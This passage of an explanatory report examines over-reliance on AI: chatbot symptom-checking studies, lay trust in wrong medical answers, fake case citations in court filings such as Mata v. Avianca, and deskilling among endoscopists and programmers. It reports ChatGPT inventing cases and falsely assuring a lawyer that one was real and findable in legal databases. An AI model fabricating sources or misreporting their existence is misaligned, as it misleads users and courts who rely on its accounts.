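Some participants clearly over-relied on the chatbot. When asked to justify their choices, two of them appeared to have treated the model as a person and judged it by its tone, with remarks such as "the AI seemed pretty confident". Anyone who followed GPT-4o's advice to lie down in a dark room would also have over-relied on it, but they could not have found the mistake by reading the reply more carefully, because the advice was sensible for a migraine and the user had not supplied the missing fact.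 By contrast, the physicians in Pakistan could check the case description for the invented electromyogram.

Other participants made the opposite error and rejected or ignored a correct suggestion. Many made both errors at once, keeping a wrong condition from a reply that also contained the right one. Participants did not record an answer before they opened the chatbot, so it isn't possible to count how often the chatbot changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

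A general warning to trust chatbots less would therefore help little. It might stop some people from accepting a false reassurance, but it would not get users to mention the symptoms they left out, and it could lead them to ignore even more of the chatbot's correct suggestions. Users also made things worse by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which is likely to get a reply about stress.

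Some users handled the model well. One user, given a kidney stone scenario, corrected Llama 3 when it misread the symptoms and then reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a reasonable check if the user remembers it, and it requires no medical knowledge beyond the symptom.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

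Developers often cite a model's exam results to support medical claims about it. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly exceeded the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

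An exam question gives the necessary facts in clinical language, and MedQA also gives a set of answers to choose from. Such questions test whether a model can use the facts to reach a diagnosis. The participants had difficulty before that step, in deciding what to type, and after it, in deciding what to keep from the model's replies. A model can therefore score higher on the exam without making either decision easier.

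Simulated patients are supposed to fill this gap. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, giving it the scenario, an instruction to behave like someone without medical knowledge, and another model to consult. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the real participants' rates.

The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios real users found hard, which makes the inflated average harder for developers to correct for. Simulated and real scores were only weakly related for the level of care. Where simulated users of GPT-4o scored 10 points higher, real users scored about 3 points higher, with an uncertainty nearly as large. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model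 and scenario, either all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

A likely reason is that a model playing a patient still has medical knowledge, whatever its instructions are, so it can recognise that the sudden onset of a headache is important. It also reads the whole scenario and reply, while a person may skim both.

### What lay readers make of wrong answers

A user might still be safe if wrong answers looked less convincing than right ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which reports three experiments with 300 online participants. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy.

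In one of the experiments, 96 people rated a mix of answers without knowing where they came from:

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated low-accuracy AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, participants who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer were right about half the time.

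The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems, because the doctors on HealthTap wrote short and sometimes garbled replies, and physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. The "low accuracy" category also included answers that three of the four physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. The stronger evidence is that readers barely distinguished between the AI's better and worse answers, with a gap of 0.15 points on whether they would follow the advice. In the checking rule, *d* is the share of errors that a check catches, and it is very low when a layperson rereads an answer to see whether it sounds right.

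These ratings came from people who imagined being the patient. Bean and colleagues observed what people did after a conversation, and found that users dropped many correct suggestions. GPT-4o users were also more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

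### Do newer models solve the problem?

An obvious objection to the Oxford results is that the models date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the company had retired the tested model and that current ones were significantly better at health questions. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the 2024 models' medical knowledge was already so accurate that it had little room for improvement, and that the problem was their interaction with people. This is a good reply to claims about better exam scores, but it doesn't rule out that newer models interact better with people.

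The Star also reports that, according to OpenAI's spokesperson, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as it did with the older model. That addresses the right weakness, but the benefit depends on how often the older model asked, which the article doesn't say. If it asked in 2% of conversations, the new one would ask in 12%, and most users would still get an answer based only on their first message.

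There is good evidence that it helps when a chatbot asks users questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. In the study, 13,917 people with real symptoms each talked to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no instructions, so users led the conversation as they would in an ordinary chat. The other four were told to gather more information before giving a final diagnosis, using either standard medical-history questions or questions the model chose.

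The researchers counted a chatbot as accurate if its first five suggestions included the diagnosis a participant reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, and each was also more accurate individually. Standard questions worked about as well as free ones, with accuracy of 77.5% and 72.1% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the standard questions was about the timing of onset, which was missing from the "terrible headache" message.

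Breda and colleagues also gave clinicians transcripts of the conversations, and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbots'. The clinicians could not ask their own questions, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a consultation. It does support Mahdi's view that medical knowledge is no longer the main obstacle.

The study is a limited test of chatbot advice. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may be wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash was itself an old model when the paper appeared. Most importantly, the researchers scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses but did not measure what participants concluded from it or what care they sought. An interview can recover much of the 26 points that the Oxford participants lost in conversation. The study does not show whether it can also recover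 any of the 34 or more points they lost afterwards, and a longer list could even make choosing harder.

A trial in China could help answer that question. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases, gave a first diagnosis and level of care, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or a search engine. Because participants answered once before using either tool, the data could show how often the model corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes and search users who finished in under three, which might have left more careful participants in the DeepSeek group. The trial ended in July 2025, and the entry, last updated that November, contains no results.

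## Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

A lawyer can check a case citation from a chatbot, whereas a person who asks one about a headache often has no way to test the reply. A citation gives the volume and page where a court's decision appears in print, so anyone can look it up in a legal database and see within minutes whether the case exists. Lawyers and people representing themselves have still cited invented cases in filings to courts around the world. The resulting court orders record in unusual detail what the filers relied on and who failed to check.

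### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened next.

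Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The reply supported this in general terms but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases. He worded each request as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT produced them. The lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions were made up.

One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a docket number, a citation to the official reports and a panel of three real judges, though one sat on a different court. Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the brief. The longer version he later gave the court is incoherent. It starts as a claim over a man's death, turns into a complaint by another man who lost his seat to overbooking, and stops without a conclusion.

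Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and could not find it. This was evidence that the case did not exist, but he testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. The order does not make clear whether he searched before filing the brief or only before a later submission.

He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. This answer was almost worthless as a check, because the same weights and the same process had produced the invented case. But the court's order doesn't show that the answer fooled him. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases. In a later declaration, he said he had asked after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases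 were fake. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

Nobody else at the firm caught the error. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court, read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers then reported that they could not find most of them, and LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT was the source on 25 May 2023, almost three months after the brief was filed.

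Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April, so he was punishing the cover-up at least as much as the original reliance.

### The count since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main worldwide count. He says his database covers decisions that deal with hallucinated content in a filing, including a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 in late December 2025. The total passed 1,200 in April 2026, with about 800 from US courts, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads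 through the legal system*, an NPR report. The latest figure is 2,334, from 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the UK, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) stresses that some are suspected or disputed cases, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

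Most of the filers have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found 885 involving people who represented themselves (about 59%) and 587 involving lawyers (about 39%). In Lee's tracker, self-represented parties account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. These figures don't show which group errs more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group drafts with AI.

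The largest penalties have grown well beyond $5,000. In March 2026, a federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Vaquill also lists a six-month suspension from practice before a federal appeals court. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment (a loss without a ruling on the merits) against a client whose lawyer had repeatedly filed invented citations.

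The typical case is much milder. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and the median was $3,000. Yearly figures from Langham (2026) suggest that fines have become less common per case. US courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in 2026 up to July (9%), though some of the 2026 cases may still lead to fines.

Judges and prosecutors have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes two US rulings. A federal judge in Mississippi issued a restraining order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on declarations by people who did not exist. The court called the errors clerical and acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026 the appeals court set aside the injunction that followed and gave the case to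 another judge. An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and had issued an order citing two cases that do not exist.

In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search.

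### Why nobody looked the case up

An invented citation has the same form as a real one. Schwartz listed the features that had persuaded him: case captions, judges from the right places, detailed facts and analysis that sounded authentic. In ordinary legal work these are good evidence, because before language models hardly anyone would have gone to the trouble of inventing them. (Why models guess when they could admit ignorance is a matter for a later section.)

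Time pressure is another common explanation, and it is plausible for someone with a court deadline and no lawyer. It doesn't explain *Mata* well, since the court had given Schwartz an extra month. Time pressure may matter more in future. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist, told NPR that AI could push firms from billing by the hour to billing by the item, which would reward lawyers who accept a first draft.

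People can also check less when several of them are involved. LoDuca relied on a colleague of more than 25 years, who relied on ChatGPT. Suppose a careful check catches 90% of invented citations. One person who always checks will miss 10%, while two people who each check only half the time, because each counts on the other, will together miss about 30%.

The checking rule, *p · d · L > c*, helps to distinguish carelessness from a calculated decision not to check. A Princeton test of a free ChatGPT model, described below, found errors in 6.57% of citations, which gives a value for *p*, the chance of an error. Suppose a look-up exposes 95% of invented cases (*d*) and takes $25 of a lawyer's time (*c*), and that an error costs the median $3,000 (*L*). The $25 check then saves about $187 on average (0.0657 × 0.95 × $3,000). If errors are independent, a brief with ten such citations has a roughly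 even chance of containing at least one bad one.

That calculation assumes that every invented citation leads to a fine. If only one in ten does, the average saving from checking drops to about $19, and a lawyer who thinks only of the fine has no reason to spend $25 on the check. But the fine is a small part of the loss. Castel pointed out that the opponent wastes money exposing the fakes, the court loses time, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Counting those losses, the check is easily worth $25. Some of this over-reliance may therefore come from people who correctly weigh the check against their own risk but leave out the harm to others.

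An opponent in court has a reason to look for mistakes, a safeguard that an ill patient using a chatbot lacks. Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases within two weeks. The safeguard is weaker when neither side has a lawyer. If the invented case appears in a judge's ruling, the parties can remove it only by going back to the court or appealing.

### Whether better models will end the problem

Charlotin thinks they largely can. He told Robert that hallucinations are mostly a technical issue, and he credits better models and tools for a decline in his figures during 2026: 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He has built an automated citation checker, so he has some stake in the technical explanation, but few people know the data better.

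The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then. Later additions will probably add more cases to the third quarter than to the first, and the gap between those quarters is only 86. By contrast, Lee's UK tracker grew from 76 entries in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) to 100 eight weeks later. Lee writes that in early 2025 he expected better technology to have solved the problem by now.

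Direct tests of free models don't show steady improvement either. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of free-tier ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of citations wrong, a statistically significant step back. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, and paid tools with access to a legal database may do better. But free models still matter because people without lawyers depend on them, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argues (quoted in Willison, 2025).

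The case counts cannot settle the question, because they measure several things at once. Roughly,

*recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share containing an invention × share of those that a court notices and writes about*

Suppose that 10,000 filings use AI, 5% of them contain an invented case, and courts write about 20% of those, so the database gains 100 cases. If AI use then grows to 100,000 filings, the error rate falls to 1%, and courts write about half of those with errors, the database gains 500, five times as many. The steep rise up to early 2026 is compatible with rapid improvement in the models, and a later fall could also mean that judges have tired of writing about the subject.

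There is no count of how many filings use AI at all, including those without errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* comes closest to providing one. It looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints filed in county courts. In Santa Clara, California, the share with such signs rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. Still, it is likely that AI use grew a great deal while the counts of filings citing nonexistent cases rose.

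A lower error rate would not automatically mean fewer fake citations in court, because people check less when they seldom find errors. "AI is just too good — but not perfect," Charlotin told NPR. Suppose a model invents 6% of its citations, and lawyers check 90% of all its citations with a method that catches 95% of the fakes. About 0.9% of the citations then reach the court as fakes. If a better model invents only 1% but lawyers stop checking, 1% reach the court, slightly more than before.

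Nobody has measured how much less people check AI output as models improve, so this is an argument about what could happen. If the 2026 decline holds up, models' accuracy has probably been improving faster than people's checking has declined. Better models may yet make wholly invented cases rare, which would reduce the harm even if people still relied on AI too much.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a company's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Checking that a case exists exposes only the first kind. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the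 client did not need to concede. The cases in such a brief are real, so finding the fault takes a lawyer who knows the dispute.

### Duties, labels and automatic checks

Courts mostly rely on a duty that long predates ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, whoever signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, whatever tool produced the draft. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, told NPR that this means reading the cases. Some courts have added more explicit rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for AI use, according to Vaquill.

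The duty to check belongs with the signer, who can do it most easily, but it has been a poor deterrent. LoDuca had signed his brief under penalty of perjury. When the *Mata* story broke, Willison hoped that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making similar mistakes, as he recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), but Vaquill's count of US lawyer cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 207 in 2025. Even lawyers already in trouble do not always check. Masnick reported in June 2026 on a legal team whose corrected brief contained further fake cases. People representing themselves for the first time are unlikely to have heard of the sanctions. Liu and colleagues note that courts' guides for them do not mention AI or invented citations, an omission that would be easy to fix.

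Heavier penalties might push lawyers to check citations more, but they can also encourage lawyers to hide what they did. Several courts have dealt with this by basing the penalty partly on how candid the lawyer was. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the fine would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming.

Some courts require lawyers to label work they produced with AI, so that judges know which briefs to double-check. Patrice objects that AI is entering nearly all the software lawyers use, so an honest lawyer would soon have to label everything, and the label would no longer help judges decide what to check. The Santa Clara figures support his objection, since a label on a third of all complaints is already of little use for finding the fake cases. Courts also can't enforce the rule with detectors whose results range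 from 10% to 98%. And as the English prosecutor's case shows, someone who has only searched the web may not realise that she has anything to disclose. A rule that requires verification applies to her whether or not she thinks she used AI.

Automatic checks make citations easier to verify. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free look-up for single citations and a service for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written before AI drafting was common, then let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web.

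| Type of error | What exposes it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | Looking up the citation and comparing names | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | Searching the text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the argument | Reading the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | 18.2% |

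The checker did best on the errors that have embarrassed lawyers most. It did badly on page numbers because free databases often lack the official ones. These figures cover the errors caught but not the rate of false alarms, which matters for a tool that a court might run on every filing. False alarms make real warnings easier to dismiss, as Schwartz's excuse shows. If a database lacks 5% of real cases and 6.57% of citations are invented, only about 58% of failed look-ups involve invented cases, and a busy lawyer can persuade himself that the case is real but missing from the database. Wider free access to court decisions would make a failed look-up much harder to explain away. Canada already has a free national database that covers most court opinions.

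Fake cases can also enter legal databases. Castel attached *Varghese* to his order as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis both briefly included its full text, according to UNC Law Library. Commercial research tools that combine a language model with a legal database also make errors, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study that the library cites.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings at or before submission. This would cover people without lawyers and would not depend on filers choosing to check. It would have caught the citation to *Varghese* at filing. However, a filer whose brief passes might take the result as proof that the cases support her argument, and someone still has to read the cases to confirm that they do.

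## Endoscopists who found fewer growths unaided after working with AI

A lawyer checking a brief must be able to tell whether the cited cases support its argument. Doctors and programmers need similar skills to check a machine's work. These skills take practice, and people who leave the work to a machine practice less. Deskilling is the resulting loss of ability.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI.

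The AI analysed the camera's images and marked possible growths on the screen. It was not a language model, but the study is still relevant to chatbots because people can come to depend on written advice as well as on marks on an image. Budzyń and colleagues also measured how well professionals did their ordinary work when the AI was off, which the trials with physicians did not measure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

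### Before and after the AI arrived

The centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction because the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

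| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If working with AI caused the whole drop, then in about 39 of the 648 later patients, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier. Most of these growths were probably not the dangerous kind, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have missed a change in their number.

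### Other explanations for the drop

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex and whether they were over 60. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

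The examinations with AI also suggest that something else changed. An earlier trial of the same device found that it increased detection by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients when the AI was on. They found them in 25.3%, which was below their rate before AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload would easily explain this, because it would lower detection both with and without AI.

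Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials had become worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. This is possible, but only if using AI made the doctors much worse within weeks.

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. At one of them, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. An unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to fall back anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Luck is a weaker explanation for the overall result, since detection fell at all four centres.

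### Less practice or less attention

If the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is unlikely to be the main reason, because the endoscopists did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of doctors this experienced would hardly change over a few months. They use this to rule out other changes over time, but it counts just as much against a rapid loss of skill from using AI.

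Attention can change faster. Budzyń and colleagues propose that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly without them. In that case she still has the skill but isn't fully using it, and her detection rate should recover some time after the AI is gone.

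*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the AI was removed altogether. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

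| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the harm may fade once the AI is gone.

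The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance, though. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, possibly because they paid little attention to it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it. The confidence interval for this group also includes a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

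A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea that using AI on some days makes doctors less attentive on others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists (53, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination units. They worked both with and without AI for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates even improved, although over three years this could have happened for reasons unrelated to AI.

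Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different concern about the same data. In groups of equal size, the doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so an unmeasured difference between the patients was the more likely cause. This dispute is about harm while the AI is in use. Okumura's team also concluded that the studies so far differ too much in length, population and method to settle whether using AI deskills doctors.

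The colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill. A temporary loss of attention is still plausible, and the Polish figures are a good reason to test for it in a randomised trial.

### Programmers learning a new library

Someone still learning has a different problem, because the AI may do the work that would have taught her the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in an experiment run through Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a language-model assistant. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

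The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half of them could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. On average, then, the programmers with AI learned considerably less and saved little or no time.

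The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes. This explanation fits the scores, but they did not test it separately.

From screen recordings, they sorted the programmers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

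| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
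| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who retyped the assistant's code by hand did not do noticeably better than those who pasted it. This suggests that effort to understand the code matters more than time spent on it. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny. More capable or curious people may ask better questions, in which case telling everyone else to ask about concepts would help less than the table suggests.

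Because the programmers were randomly assigned, this experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but it supports a narrower claim. The programmers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last a month. They also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for a job. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other controlled experiments. AI improved performance on the task but left later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and the results depended a lot on how the interaction was designed. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups, and the usage data that cover large numbers of people don't measure what they learned.

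### A weaker check on the machine

People also need the skills in these studies to catch a machine's errors. An endoscopist has to spot the growths that the AI fails to mark, and a programmer who can't debug will have trouble reviewing code from a model. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 adenomas and the doctor notices 70% of the other 10, so together they miss 3. If her detection rate falls to 50% while the AI performs as well as before, they miss 5.

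When checks catch fewer errors, there is less reason to make them, so a sensible person checks less often, gets less practice and may become even worse at it. An endoscopist may not notice this decline, because there is no immediate sign when she and the AI both miss an adenoma. A warning to think again is of little use to someone who never learned what to look for, though it might have helped the physicians in Pakistan.

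### Skills that people might safely give up

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can focus on others. An endoscopist, for example, might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilot, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

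Forgetting long division puts few people in danger because calculators are almost never wrong and almost always at hand. Losing a skill can also be safe if something else catches the machine's errors, as a database look-up does with invented citations. Autopilot is less reassuring. Budzyń and two of his co-authors, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, cite aviation as a field where too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. They also describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

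The AI in the Polish study did not meet the standard set by calculators. It was deliberately turned off on some days, and doctors using it found no more adenomas than they had on their own a few months earlier. If the AI had eroded their skill, it wasn't making up for the loss. Language models are even harder to treat like calculators because they can be available all day and wrong without any visible sign, whereas people know they have to rely on themselves when a tool is off.

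Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with the AI off. Separate measurement is worthwhile, because the Polish centres could not have noticed a drop without it. The case for AI-off practice is weaker, because the Polish endoscopists already did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the drop, ordinary work without it was not enough to prevent the drop, and practice would probably have to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

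People also have to leave the AI off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning.

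## How confident wording affects what users believe

A person who lacks the skill to check an answer can still judge it by how sure it sounds. Two participants in the Oxford symptom study seem to have done this with their chatbot. The habit is reasonable with a good doctor or mechanic, who will usually say when a problem is outside their experience. It works with a language model only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and by roughly as much as the wording suggests.

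### Calibration

If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose someone asks a model 200 questions and has it state a percentage with each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |

The model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives more weight to rows with more answers:

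*ECE* = sum over all rows of (answers in the row ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here that is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.135.

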